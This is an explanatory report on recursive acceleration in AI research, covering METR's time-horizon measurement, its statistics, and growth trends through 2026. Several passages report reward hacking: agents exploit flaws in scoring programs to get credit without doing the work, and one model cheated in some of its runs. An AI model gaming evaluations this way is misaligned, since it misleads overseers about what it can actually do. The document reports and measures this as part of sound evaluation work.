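# Task horizons and research uplift as measures of recursive acceleration in AI

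## What is recursive acceleration, and what would measure it?

Recursive acceleration is the possibility that AI systems speed up the research that produces their successors, so that AI progress gets faster. The idea goes back to 1965. It has recently become something to measure as well as debate, because AI systems now take part in AI research and development (R&D) on a large scale. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026) reports that these systems write most of the code at the companies that build them.

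Researchers look for recursive acceleration mainly with two measures. One is the time horizon of an AI agent, a model that works through a task by itself, running programs and using other tools. An agent's 50% time horizon is the length of task at which a statistical fit predicts it will succeed half the time, with length measured by how long a skilled human needs for the task. The other is uplift, the factor by which a person or organisation gets more done with AI than without it. Neither measures acceleration, and how far each falls short depends on what people claim will accelerate.

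### Good's argument, and four things it runs together

The original argument comes from the statistician I. J. Good, whose *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965) defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses any human in every intellectual activity. Because designing machines is an intellectual activity, such a machine could design better machines than people can, and Good concluded that an "intelligence explosion" would "unquestionably" follow. The argument depends on this step repeating, which Good left implicit and *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (Ord, 2026) spells out: one system builds a second, the second builds a third, and each is better at building than the last.

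"Unquestionably" is too strong, because a machine's ability to design a better machine does not settle how much better the new one will be, or how soon it will arrive. Suppose the first redesign gains 10 points on some scale of ability, and each later redesign gains half as much as the one before. Machines could then go on designing better machines forever without the total gain ever passing 20 points. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) makes the more general objection that ideas may get harder to find as research uses up the easy ones, or that the process may have to wait for something that intelligence alone does not supply, such as computing power.

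They also separate four concepts that discussions of Good's argument tend to merge. A feedback loop exists whenever a system's output later becomes its input. Most technologies have some such loop, as when better chips power better tools for designing chips, and AI has had them for a long time. R&D automatability is a much stronger condition. It requires that AI can make technical improvements on its own that are at least equivalent to those of human researchers, at equal cost. This condition concerns ability, so a laboratory could meet it and still employ people because of regulation or slow adoption.

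Self-sustaining acceleration means that AI systems can speed up progress in AI capabilities without growth in outside inputs such as human labour and training compute. An intelligence explosion, in the economists' strict sense, means that capabilities go to infinity in a finite time.

Ord doubts that anybody in the field believes growth will literally become infinite. The equations describe part of a trajectory, and something stops the real process before that point. He also shows that growth can outrun every exponential (any process with a constant percentage growth rate) without becoming infinite at any particular date. Chan and colleagues use "intelligence explosion" more loosely, for AI-driven progress that compresses years of advances into months or less. The software-driven form that concerns them requires self-sustaining acceleration.

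"Recursive self-improvement", the usual name for the whole subject, is the least settled term of all. Two of the nine economists describe several uses of it in a note for METR, a research organisation that assesses risks from frontier AI. Some people, including Andrej Karpathy and Elon Musk, apply it whenever a model's capabilities feed back into improving models. Others require faster-than-exponential growth, and Marina Favaro and Jack Clark of Anthropic reserve the term for a technology that has fully automated its own improvement. Ord's definition is broader and includes cases where humans still do almost all of the work, or where the gains fizzle out. Sunehag (2026), in *From Grind to Grasp*, requires that each successor be able to make a comparable further improvement with less work. By that standard, AI progress could speed up in calendar time because more people and machines work on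 it, without any recursive self-improvement. Whether a company "has reached" recursive self-improvement therefore depends on the definition, which is why the economists ask about self-sustaining acceleration instead.

### One jump or a rising rate

The most important distinction for measurement is whether AI speeds up its own progress once or repeatedly. Suppose better methods double the efficiency of AI software every 4.5 months, a recent estimate that Chan and colleagues take as their starting point. If a new generation of coding agents then doubles the pace of research, and nothing changes after that, every later doubling takes 2.25 months. This is recursive acceleration because AI has raised the rate of AI progress, but the rate rises only once.

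In the other case, each gain in efficiency speeds up the research that finds the next one. Chan and colleagues consider a world where AI has completely taken over AI research. Using historical estimates of how research effort turns into progress, they find that each doubling of software efficiency would take about 76% as long as the one before. The table shows the total number of months needed to reach a given number of doublings.

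| Doublings completed | Pace unchanged | Pace doubles once | Pace keeps rising |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4.5 | 2.3 | 4.5 |
| 2 | 9.0 | 4.5 | 7.9 |
| 4 | 18.0 | 9.0 | 12.5 |
| 6 | 27.0 | 13.5 | 15.1 |
| 8 | 36.0 | 18.0 | 16.7 |
| 9 | 40.5 | 20.3 | 17.2 |

The single jump is ahead for about the first sixteen months. After a year it has produced five doublings, while the case with shrinking intervals has produced three. Someone who asked only whether progress is faster than it used to be would therefore find stronger evidence in the single jump, even though it does not accelerate again. To distinguish the two cases, one needs several consecutive readings that show whether the intervals between doublings keep shrinking.

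By the ninth doubling, progress is more than ten times as fast as it was originally, and what used to take a year takes about five weeks. This result depends on the generous assumptions that computing power and data don't run short, and that the historical relation between effort and progress holds for a research workforce far larger than any economists have studied.

### The fast-takeoff thesis in testable form

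Fast takeoff is the thesis that automating AI research will multiply the rate of AI progress within months or a year or two. To test it, someone must specify which rate is multiplied, by what factor, and from what starting date. Chan and colleagues acknowledge that a precise, checkable definition of an intelligence explosion remains future work, but their worked example gives usable numbers. In it, the growth rate of software efficiency rises tenfold in about a year and a half, while computing hardware stays roughly constant.

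They focus on software because a lab can use an improved model for research almost immediately, whereas better chips require years of manufacturing and construction.

It is still an open question when recursive acceleration begins. In the gradual version, it begins while people still do part of the research. Each generation of AI takes over a larger share of the tasks, so each software advance speeds up more of the work that leads to the next one. If this version is right, the pace of progress should already be rising from one model generation to the next, well before human researchers are no longer needed. Measurements from 2025 and 2026 can therefore be evidence for or against it.

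On the threshold version, the large acceleration starts only after full automation, because any necessary step that still needs a human limits the pace of the whole process. *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* (Davidson and Houlden, 2025) sets the threshold at AI that can replace each human researcher at a company with 30 equally capable systems, each thinking 30 times as fast as a human, which gives 900 times the thinking time per researcher. Most of the theoretical literature is about whether, after this point, the automated workforce would grow fast enough to outpace the rising difficulty of finding new ideas.

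A steady trend in 2026 would be evidence against the gradual version of recursive acceleration, but not against the threshold version. For now, evidence about the threshold version has to be indirect. It includes signs of how close AI is to doing the whole job of AI research, and estimates of whether experiments, data or long training runs would slow the process afterwards.

### From a finished task to the next model

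AI can accelerate its own development only if each step in a chain leads to the next. An agent completes a research task. A researcher who can hand over such tasks works faster. The laboratory as a whole then progresses faster, and its next model is better than it would otherwise have been. That model speeds up research by more than its predecessor did, and the chain starts again with research already moving faster.

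| Link in the chain | What measures it | What the measurement leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| An agent completes a task | Time horizon | Whether test tasks resemble real research |
| A researcher works faster | Uplift studies and staff surveys | Whether the time saved was what held the laboratory back |
| The laboratory progresses faster | Growth of algorithmic efficiency | How much of it is due to AI, and how much to more staff and computing power |
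| The next model is better | Capability indices | Which input produced the gain |
| The better model speeds research further | No established measurement | |

The most serious gap is in measuring how greater capability affects the rate of algorithmic progress, which the economists in the METR note call the most uncertain relationship in their model. Uplift studies usually compare work with AI to work without it, but recursive acceleration depends on how much more a slightly better model helps. If a laboratory's staff get twice as much done with this year's model, we can't infer from that alone whether they will get 2.1 or 4 times as much done with next year's. Cunningham and colleagues call for a randomised trial that varies the model's capability, and they know of no existing study that reports its results in a form they could use.

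### Compute, algorithmic efficiency and the capability index

A better model can also come from a bigger budget. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that training compute, the computing power used to train the released model, has grown four- to fivefold a year since 2010. Any rise in capability therefore reflects both better research and more hardware. The two are also linked, because better models bring in revenue and investment that pay for more chips.

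Laboratories also use computing power for experiments and inference. Experimental compute goes into trying out ideas, including training runs whose results never reach a product. By another estimate in the same paper, OpenAI used about 90% of its R&D compute for experiments in 2024 and 10% for final training runs. Inference compute runs finished models, for customers or as research assistants, so it determines the size of the AI workforce.

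Chan and colleagues estimate that this workforce could number about 20 million researchers, though the figure could be off by a factor of ten either way. OpenAI can generate roughly 10 trillion tokens (words or pieces of words) a day. On a test of AI research skills, agents produced about 500,000 tokens in runs of up to eight hours, which is counted as one researcher's working day. The estimate assumes expert-level AI that costs no more to run than today's models, and it leaves out the compute those researchers would need to test their ideas.

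Algorithmic efficiency is the part of progress that comes from better methods rather than hardware. Cunningham and colleagues define it as the inverse of the training compute needed to reach a given level of capability, so a method that reaches the same level with half the compute doubles efficiency. By 2026, in their example, better methods had reduced the training compute needed to predict text as well as GPT-2, a language model from 2019, by a factor of about 700.

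Estimates of the general rate at which algorithmic efficiency improves range from about threefold a year, counting only the initial training on text, to tenfold for the whole process. The range is wide because nobody observes algorithmic efficiency directly. Analysts usually take the rise in capability, subtract what the extra compute explains, and credit the remainder to better methods, so any error in the compute figures also distorts the estimate of how much methods improved. Those figures are uncertain for models released since 2024, the period in which AI might have begun to speed up research.

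The calculation also needs a measure of capability that outlasts any single benchmark, such as the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), since models typically reach the top of a benchmark within months or a few years. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) describes the method, which gives each model a capability value and each benchmark a difficulty and a slope. It assumes that a model's score rises along an S-shaped curve as its capability passes the benchmark's difficulty, reaching 50% where the two are equal. Fitting all available scores together puts models on one scale, even those that have no benchmark in common. Epoch AI, the research organisation that maintains the index, fixes the scale by setting Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150, so only differences between models and changes in the rate of improvement over time are meaningful.

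The index is useful for detecting acceleration because its fit uses neither release dates nor training compute, so a bend in the trend cannot come from a built-in assumption about how progress unfolds. Its main weakness is that it gives each model a single number. Ho and colleagues say that one value cannot capture what a model can do, and Epoch AI warns that highly specialised models may score low. If AI systems improved mostly at AI research and little at anything else, the feedback loop could strengthen while the index rose only modestly.

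The ECI and the time horizon are strongly correlated. When Epoch AI launched the index, a 5-point gain corresponded to roughly one doubling of METR's time horizon. Ho and colleagues found that capability values from benchmarks account for 85% of the variation in the logarithm of the horizon. Both measures draw on test performance, so if both show progress speeding up, that is weaker evidence than two independent measurements would provide.

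## How is an AI system's task horizon measured?

The time horizon method measures a task's difficulty by how long people take to complete it, unlike the Epoch Capabilities Index. Researchers time skilled humans on a set of tasks, run an AI agent on the same tasks, and fit a curve that relates the agent's chance of success to the human times.

Kwa, West and colleagues at METR introduced the method in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), using 170 tasks. In January 2026 METR moved to a revised suite of 228 tasks, which it calls Time Horizon 1.1, but kept the procedure largely the same.

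### The tasks and how METR scores them

*Finally, A Way to Measure AI Progress; Everyone's Misreading It* points out that no existing benchmark had both questions easy enough for GPT-2 and questions hard enough for the models of 2025. METR therefore combined three sets of tasks.

| Suite | Tasks, original | Tasks, Time Horizon 1.1 | Human time | What counts as success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SWAA (software atomic actions) | 66 | 66 | 1 to 30 seconds | The correct answer |
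| HCAST (Human-Calibrated Autonomy Software Tasks) | 97 | 157 | 1 minute to 30 hours | The target score that the humans also aim for |
| RE-Bench | 7 | 5 | 8 hours | The average score of people who worked for 7 to 9 hours |

A typical SWAA question, identifying which of four files is a shell script, takes a person about three seconds. HCAST covers software engineering, machine learning, cybersecurity and general reasoning. Its tasks include finding and fixing a bug in the input files of a molecular simulation (9 minutes) and speeding up a program for testing trading strategies by writing custom code for a graphics processor (8 hours). RE-Bench consists of open-ended problems in machine-learning research engineering, such as making a training script run as fast as possible without changing what it does. Kwa and colleagues wrote the SWAA questions because models from before 2023 fail almost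 everything in the other two suites.

A program scores every attempt. Some tasks are marked simply right or wrong, while others are scored on a continuous scale, and METR converts those scores to a pass or a fail using the thresholds in the table. The conversion matters because an agent can get half marks on a task much more easily than it can match a human half the time. When Kwa and colleagues used the continuous scores instead, the 50% horizon of Claude 3.7 Sonnet rose from about one hour to nearly two.

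Automatic scoring also limits which tasks can be in the suite. Each task needs clear instructions and a result that a program can check, and none involves working with other people or agents. The measurement doesn't show whether long horizons on such tasks carry over to real research.

### Timing the humans

METR hired professionals in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, who averaged about five years of relevant experience. Most had attended one of the world's top 100 universities. They worked in the same computing environment as the agents. METR recorded their screens and audio, and paid them bonuses for succeeding and for being faster than others. For the SWAA questions, METR used its own employees and a purpose-built web application, because the usual set-up adds seconds or tens of seconds to every measurement. The original study drew on more than 800 human attempts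 totalling 2,529 hours.

These people knew their field but knew little or nothing about the particular project. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, the page where it publishes its current estimates, compares them to a new hire or a freelance contractor. When Kwa and colleagues gave contractors several issues from one of METR's own code repositories, the contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as the staff who maintained the code. One issue took a maintainer 5 minutes and a contractor 81. The agents' success rates on these issues fitted the contractors' times much better than the maintainers', so a two-hour horizon means two hours of work for a capable outsider.

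For most tasks, METR sets the length to the geometric mean of the times of successful human attempts. If one person needs one hour and another needs four, the geometric mean is two hours and the ordinary average is two and a half. Human completion times vary by multiples, and a few very slow attempts pull an ordinary average upwards. Kwa and colleagues also found that the geometric mean predicts the agents' success better than the ordinary average does. All RE-Bench tasks instead count as eight hours long, because participants had a fixed eight hours in which to score as high as they could.

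Leaving out failed attempts is harder to justify. Only 286 of the 558 human attempts at HCAST and RE-Bench succeeded. Kwa and colleagues argue that many of the failures are irrelevant to AI because some participants lacked the right expertise and the pay scheme rewarded people for giving up early and moving on to a task they were more likely to finish. But if only the quickest people finish a hard task, their times underestimate its length, which makes the agents' horizons too short as well.

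The same failures explain why Kwa and colleagues found a 50% horizon of only about an hour and a half when they applied their method to the human participants, who could spend up to eight hours on a task. The researchers consider this figure artificially low, so an AI agent whose horizon passes a given number of hours has not necessarily overtaken people.

Many tasks have no usable human completion time. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, report that 29% of the tasks in Time Horizon 1.1 rely on an expert's estimate instead. The share is much higher among the longest tasks. Only 5 of the 31 tasks that METR rates at eight hours or more have a measured human completion time.

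### Running the agent

A language model only produces text, so METR combines it with a scaffold, a program that gives the model tools and carries out its commands. In the simplest version, the model writes one command, the scaffold runs it and returns the output, and the cycle repeats until the model submits an answer or reaches a usage limit. Kwa and colleagues used a more elaborate scaffold for o1, a reasoning model from OpenAI that had trouble with tools. At each step, o1 drafted a plan, three commands based on it, and three that did not use it. The model then rated all six commands twice, and the scaffold ran the one with the best average rating.

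METR now uses a small set of development tasks, which do not count towards the result, to choose a scaffold for each model and adjust it where needed. The measured horizon therefore describes the model and scaffold together. When METR moved its evaluations to a different software framework and reran the original tasks, the horizon of OpenAI's o3 fell from 94 to 78 minutes, while that of Claude Sonnet 4.5 rose from 122 to 164 minutes. Both changes were well within the margin of error.

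The agent then makes six independent attempts at each task in the full suite (Kwa and colleagues used eight). Repeated attempts are necessary because the same model can succeed on one and fail on the next.

METR checks runs for reward hacking, in which an agent gets a high score by exploiting a flaw in the scoring program without doing the work. Language models and keyword searches flag suspicious runs, and staff also look for them by hand. Several human reviewers then examine the flagged runs and correct the scores where necessary. METR also checks whether the agent had enough tokens, since a failure might otherwise reflect the token limit instead of the model's ability. The whole process usually takes at least one to two weeks.

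### From passes and failures to a horizon

Many tasks belong to families of variants, such as one that asks for crossword puzzles of different sizes. An agent that can do one variant can probably do the others, so counting each at full value would give the family too much influence. Kwa and colleagues give every task from a family of size n a weight of 1/√n, so a family of nine tasks counts as much as three unrelated tasks.

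The next step is to fit an S-shaped curve, the logistic function, to the weighted results:

p(t) = 1 / (1 + exp(−b(log₂ h − log₂ t)))

Here p(t) is the predicted chance of success on a task that a human completes in time t, h is the 50% horizon, and b is the slope, which sets how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. When t equals h, the two logarithms cancel and p is one half. Because the logarithms have base 2, b gives the effect of one doubling in task length. METR's own formula uses natural logarithms, which changes the value of b but leaves the curve the same.

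A computer searches for the pair of values h and b that makes the observed passes and failures most probable. It fits each agent separately, so one agent's results do not affect another's horizon. The fit does not use release dates.

The formula assumes that every doubling of human time makes a task harder for AI by the same amount. Nguyen and Fithian tested this on METR's data for 26 models by fitting a flexible curve to the relation between human time and difficulty. The curve was close to a straight line over most of the range but nearly flat between 2 and 30 minutes, so a 20-minute task in the suite is barely harder for AI than a 3-minute one. Going from a 3-minute to a 30-minute horizon is therefore a much smaller achievement than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases. The curve also predicted results on held-out tasks better than the straight line did.

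### A worked example

Claude Opus 4.5, which Anthropic released in November 2025, had a 50% horizon of 4 hours 49 minutes and an 80% horizon of 27 minutes on the original suite. These figures are historical and are included to illustrate the method. METR has since changed the tasks and corrected an error in the fit, and newer models have much longer horizons.

The two readings are enough to recover the whole curve. At the 80% horizon, the formula requires

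0.8 = 1 / (1 + exp(−b(log₂ 289 − log₂ 27))),

with both times in minutes. Solving for the exponent gives b × log₂(289/27) = ln 4, or b × 3.42 = 1.39. The slope b is therefore about 0.4.

For a one-hour task, log₂(289/60) is 2.27. Multiplying by 0.405 gives 0.92, and 1/(1 + exp(−0.92)) is 0.71, so the model should succeed about 71% of the time. For a 16-hour task, log₂(289/960) is −1.73, multiplying by 0.405 gives −0.70, and the predicted success rate is about 33%.

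With this slope, each doubling of task length multiplies the odds of success by exp(−0.405), or about two thirds. The chance of success is 50% at 4 hours 49 minutes and 40% (odds of 2 to 3) at about nine and a half hours. It declines gradually, with no sharp drop at the 50% horizon, so an agent can complete some tasks several times longer than its horizon and fail at others that take a person only a few minutes.

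The ratio between the 50% and 80% horizons depends only on the slope. Among the models in the original study, the 80% horizon was four to six times shorter than the 50% horizon, which corresponds to slopes between about 0.5 and 0.7. For Opus 4.5, it was almost eleven times shorter, at 27 minutes compared with nearly five hours. The 80% horizon is more informative for someone who needs a dependable agent.

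Part of that shallow slope may come from the choice of curve. The logistic function predicts almost certain success on very easy tasks, so when a strong model fails a few of them, the entire fitted curve becomes flatter. METR demonstrated this with a later model, Claude Opus 4.6, by counting all its attempts at tasks under 15 minutes as successes. Its 80% horizon nearly doubled, to over two hours, but its 50% horizon, the headline figure, fell from 12 hours to 9 because the steeper curve also drops sooner on long tasks.

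Until March 2026, METR's fitting procedure penalized steep slopes, which flattened the curves further. Removing this penalty reduced the 50% horizons of recent models by up to 20%.

Researchers disagree more about the 80% horizon. The other reasonable curves METR tried mostly shortened recent 50% horizons, by up to 35%, and lengthened 80% horizons, by up to 100%. A reanalysis titled *(Updated) METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories* argues instead that METR's 80% horizons are about ten times too long, because METR does not model how much tasks of the same length vary in difficulty. The 80% horizon is more useful in principle, but it will be less certain than the 50% horizon until researchers resolve this disagreement.

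### The confidence interval

METR's intervals show how much a horizon depends on the particular tasks in the suite. To calculate them, METR draws a new set of task families at random from the existing ones, so that some appear more than once and others not at all. It does the same with the tasks in each family and the attempts at each task, then fits the curve again. After thousands of repetitions, the middle 95% of the resulting horizons forms the interval.

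On the original suite, METR reported an interval for Opus 4.5's task horizon from 1 hour 50 minutes to just over 21 hours. The upper end was so high because only 14 tasks lasted eight hours or more, which left little data to constrain the curve for long tasks. Time Horizon 1.1 more than doubled the number of long tasks. The estimate for Opus 4.5 rose to 5 hours 20 minutes, and its interval narrowed to between 2 hours 50 minutes and about 12 hours.

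Much of this uncertainty affects all models in the same way. If METR had happened to choose harder tasks, every horizon would be lower, so two models with overlapping intervals may still differ clearly in ability. For the same reason, Kwa and colleagues are more confident in the trend across models than in any single horizon.

A few tasks can still greatly change one model's measured horizon. About 15% of the suite is public, and to check whether this gave models an advantage, METR fitted the curve to the private tasks alone. Most 50% horizons changed by less than 10%, but Opus 4.6's dropped by 40%, from about 12 hours to about 7. Almost all of the difference came from its high scores on RE-Bench, which has only five tasks in the current suite. METR thinks the scores are legitimate, and Anthropic said it had not trained the model on any of the public tasks.

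The intervals treat the human times as exact, but those times are very imprecise. METR estimates that 80% of single human attempts fall within a factor of about three of a task's true length, and 80% of expert estimates within a factor of four. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026), a pseudonymous reanalysis, found that adding this uncertainty widened the intervals by only 14%. Errors that all point in the same direction are a bigger concern. The same reanalysis found that accounting for failed human attempts would raise horizons by 28 to 47%.

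METR's work on noisy times suggests a correction in the opposite direction. Tasks with the longest recorded times are disproportionately ones whose times were overestimated, which makes the strongest models look better than they are. Correcting for this might lower the 50% horizon of Opus 4.6 by 25 to 40%, though METR considers the size of the effect very uncertain. The two corrections may partly cancel out, but neither analysis shows by how much.

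The suite also has no tasks longer than 30 hours, and METR has warned since May 2026 that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable. In November 2026, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) presented a further update from METR. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), the update includes far longer tasks than the original suite, as well as more open-ended ones.

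### What a horizon does not mean

The hours in a task horizon describe an amount of human labour, as METR (2026) explains in a note on misinterpretations. The most common mistake is to read them as running time, as though an agent with a five-hour horizon could work for five hours before it breaks down. Agents are typically several times faster than people on tasks they complete, partly because they often write a program in one go where a person would revise it repeatedly. An agent could also run for days without having a long horizon if it only repeated something simple.

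An eight-hour horizon also doesn't mean that AI can do a full day of anybody's job, or any particular share of jobs. The measurement covers mainly software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and METR expects horizons across all economically valuable work to differ by several orders of magnitude. An experienced employee knows things about the project that the timed contractors didn't, and most jobs involve working with other people and pursuing goals that a program can't score.

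An agent's success rate at its 50% horizon can reflect both differences between tasks and variation between attempts at the same task. METR found both in GPT-5, which had a 50% horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and 3 hours, GPT-5 succeeded every time on about a third, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. Trying again after a failure would therefore help with some tasks but not others. Nguyen and Fithian found the same pattern across the whole dataset. In 83% of cases, all of a model's attempts at a task had the same result, whereas independent attempts with the fitted probabilities would have agreed in only about 60%.

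A 50% success rate is too low for most practical purposes, so one might want a horizon at 99%. With the slope from the worked example, the formula gives Opus 4.5 a 99% horizon of about seven seconds, but that number reflects the assumed shape of the curve far more than anything METR observed. To measure it properly, METR would need a great many very short tasks with almost no errors in them. If one task in a hundred had a faulty scoring program, even a perfect agent could not exceed 99%.

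The definition of a task also matters, because otherwise anyone could inflate a horizon by adding small jobs together. A thousand separate one-hour maths problems would take a person 1,000 hours, but METR counts them as a one-hour task done a thousand times, because a thousand people or copies of an agent could each solve one without knowing what the others had done. METR's typical example of a long task is debugging a complex system, where each repair exposes a new fault that only someone who remembers the earlier attempts can understand.

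## How fast are task horizons growing, and what does the growth show?

The longest 50% horizon METR has measured rose from under four minutes in early 2023 to 16 hours or more in the spring of 2026. METR's estimates of the doubling time range from about three to about seven months, depending on which years and tasks it includes, and the shortest estimates come from the most recent years. Recursive acceleration would produce that pattern, but so would a change in how laboratories train their models or a quirk of the horizon scale.

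### The readings and their doubling times

Most of the readings below come from METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026), published before METR corrected its fitting procedure in March 2026. The reading for Claude Opus 4.6 includes the correction, and its interval comes from Lee's *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (2026).

| Model | Release | 50% horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
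| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 3.5 minutes | 1.6 to 6.9 minutes |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | February 2025 | 1 hour | 32 minutes to 1 hour 46 minutes |
| o3 | April 2025 | 2 hours | 1 hour 14 minutes to 3 hours 21 minutes |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 3 hours 34 minutes | 2 to 8 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 5 hours 20 minutes | 2 hours 50 minutes to 12 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | 12 hours | 5 to 66 hours |
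| Claude Mythos Preview | METR's reading: May 2026 | 16 hours or more | Beyond the suite's reliable range |

Kwa and colleagues estimated a doubling time of 207 days, or about seven months, from models released between 2019 and March 2025. In January 2026, METR recalculated it with newer models, using both the original and revised task suites.

| Models released since | Original suite | Time Horizon 1.1 |
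|---|---|---|
| 2019 | 196 days (162 to 223) | 196 days, using original readings for the three oldest models |
| 2023 | 165 days (129 to 211) | 131 days (107 to 161) |
| 2024 | 109 days | 89 days |

Horizons grow about 3.6-fold a year at a doubling time of 196 days and about 17-fold at 89 days. Growth is faster when measured from a later starting year, whichever suite METR uses, so the new tasks alone don't explain the speed-up. But the 89-day figure is the least certain in the table, because METR gives no interval for it and the revised suite covers only 14 models, some of which came out before 2024.

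The change of suite accounts for part of the difference. Opus 4.5's horizon was 54 times as long as the first GPT-4's on the original suite and 91 times as long on the revised one. The ratio rose because GPT-4's estimate fell by 35% while Opus 4.5's rose by 11%. This adds about three quarters of a doubling to the measured growth between the two models, although neither model changed. METR thinks the new tasks probably come from a slightly different distribution of difficulty, because it had no rigid rule for selecting them.

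The new doubling time since 2023, 131 days, lies within the old interval of 129 to 211 days. This is less reassuring than it seems, because the interval allows for an entirely new set of tasks, but the two suites share 155 tasks, some in revised form.

In November 2026, Kinniment and colleagues reported a doubling time of about 3.6 months (roughly 110 days, or tenfold growth a year) on a third suite, TH2, which adds much longer tasks. This is much shorter than the original paper's seven months, but longer than January's estimate of 89 days. METR's figures therefore support a lasting speed-up compared with the years before 2024. They provide no evidence that the doubling time kept shrinking during 2026, but because the tasks changed between the two estimates, a small difference between them can't be interpreted.

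### Why the newest readings are the least certain

Estimating an agent's 50% horizon requires tasks the agent fails as well as tasks it passes. If an agent passed every task in the suite, there would be no best estimate, because a longer horizon would always make the results slightly more probable. Frontier models came close to this point in early 2026, when METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026) described even the expanded suite as nearly saturated.

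The interval for Opus 4.6's task horizon runs from 5 to 66 hours. That range spans 3.7 doublings, or almost a year of progress at 89 days per doubling. The central estimate of 12 hours was twice that of GPT-5.2, released two months earlier, which helped create the impression that progress was speeding up. Lee concludes that Opus 4.6 is clearly better but that nobody can tell by how much, so the apparent acceleration may be a statistical artefact.

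METR's choice of method also matters most for the strongest models. The penalty on steep curves that METR removed in March 2026 had mistakenly raised the 50% horizons of strong models and lowered those of weak ones, which made growth look slightly faster than it was. Other plausible changes would also lower the strongest models' horizons. When METR treated every task longer than eight hours as an eight-hour task, recent models' horizons fell by 10 to 15% and older models' horizons changed less. Some models still had horizons above eight hours, which suggests that wildly overestimated task lengths are not the main reason for the long horizons.

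METR also tested which curve best predicted an agent's results on task families left out of the fit. A logistic curve with the same slope for every model did best. METR's published method estimates a separate slope for each model, which apparently adds more noise than information.

An error in a single reading has little effect on a trend that covers many doublings. At one doubling every 89 days, the task horizon would double almost eight times between January 2024 and the release of Opus 4.5. If the last reading were twice as high as it should be, there would be almost seven doublings, and the doubling time would be about 102 days, still far shorter than 196 days. The same error would completely change a comparison between two models released a few months apart. The speed-up since 2024 is therefore much better supported than any further speed-up within 2026.

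Cheating adds a different kind of uncertainty. METR's evaluation of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June 2026 produced three horizons, one for each way of scoring the runs in which the model cheated. Counting such a run as a failure may understate what the model could have done honestly, while counting it as a success credits the model with work it did not do. Leaving the run out avoids both problems but discards data, which are already scarce for the longest tasks. If newer models find more flaws in the scoring programs than older ones did, the measured growth rate also depends on how METR treats cheating.

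The 2026 record also has gaps. METR warns that its tracker does not include all of the most capable models. When METR added Mythos Preview in May, it had not published horizons for Claude Opus 4.7, GPT-5.5 or Grok 4.3.

Adding longer tasks lets METR measure longer horizons, but the results still depend on which tasks it selects. In April 2026, when horizons on the existing suite were above 12 hours, METR's *MirrorCode* (2026) reported that agents could already complete some coding tasks that would take people weeks, such as reimplementing a 16,000-line program. An agent that rebuilds an existing program has a precise target, which many other long projects lack. A suite with many such tasks would give the same agent a much longer horizon than a suite with few.

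### More computing power and more money

Training compute has grown exponentially since before the horizon series began. Steady growth in compute could explain a steady doubling of the horizon without any contribution from AI, but it does not by itself explain why the doubling time became shorter. That would require compute to have grown faster than before, or laboratories to have used it more effectively.

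Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025), in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, set out a model of this relationship. In simplified form,

g_H = a·g_C + b·g_A

where g_H, g_C and g_A are the growth rates of the horizon, training compute and algorithmic efficiency, and a and b are the horizon's elasticities: how strongly it responds to each of the other two. Researchers need computing power to test new methods, and better methods get harder to find. In the model, algorithmic efficiency can therefore keep growing at a steady rate only if compute does too. If g_A is some fixed multiple r of g_C, then

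g_H = (a + b·r)·g_C

and horizon growth is proportional to compute growth.

Slower compute growth could therefore delay longer horizons by years. Suppose horizons double every four months while compute grows 4.5-fold a year. If compute growth slowed to about 2.1-fold a year, half the exponential rate, horizons would double only every eight months. Better methods would not make up the difference, because they would also arrive more slowly. Whitfill, Snodin and Becker apply their model to OpenAI's projections of its own compute. In one case, a one-month horizon at 80% reliability arrives seven years later than it would if the trend simply continued.

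Their result depends on the disputed assumption that g_A and g_C move together. If AI systems could do research well enough to compensate for slower growth in compute, g_A could stay high while g_C fell. Because the model excludes this possibility, it can be used to estimate how much a compute slowdown would matter without self-sustaining acceleration, but not to determine whether such acceleration exists.

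The speed-up since 2024 also fits poorly with a strictly proportional relationship between compute growth and horizon growth. The doubling time fell from 196 days to 110, so the growth rate rose by almost 80%, and compute growth should have risen by about as much. But according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), METR is confident that faster compute growth did not cause the recent speed-up at Anthropic. That finding comes from an index of benchmark scores, and other laboratories may differ. If it holds more widely, the speed-up must come from how laboratories use their compute.

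Revenue from better models can also create a feedback loop that looks like recursive acceleration. If that revenue pays for more chips and researchers, the task horizon can grow faster because of AI, even if people still do all the research. Unlike a loop driven by automated researchers, this one depends on customers and investors continuing to spend more, so it would not sustain itself if outside inputs stopped growing.

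### Training on tasks that a program can check

A change in training methods explains the timing better than compute alone. In reinforcement learning, a model attempts many tasks, and training strengthens the behaviour that led to success. Newsroom America reports that this method has driven gains in coding and mathematics, where a program can check the answer. It is harder to use when success is poorly defined or takes a long time to confirm, as when choosing a new research direction.

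All the tasks in METR's first two suites are checkable. If laboratories shifted their training towards such tasks from 2024, horizons would have risen faster even without faster progress in other abilities. OpenAI fully released o1, its first reasoning model, in December 2024, with a horizon of about 40 minutes, roughly ten times GPT-4's.

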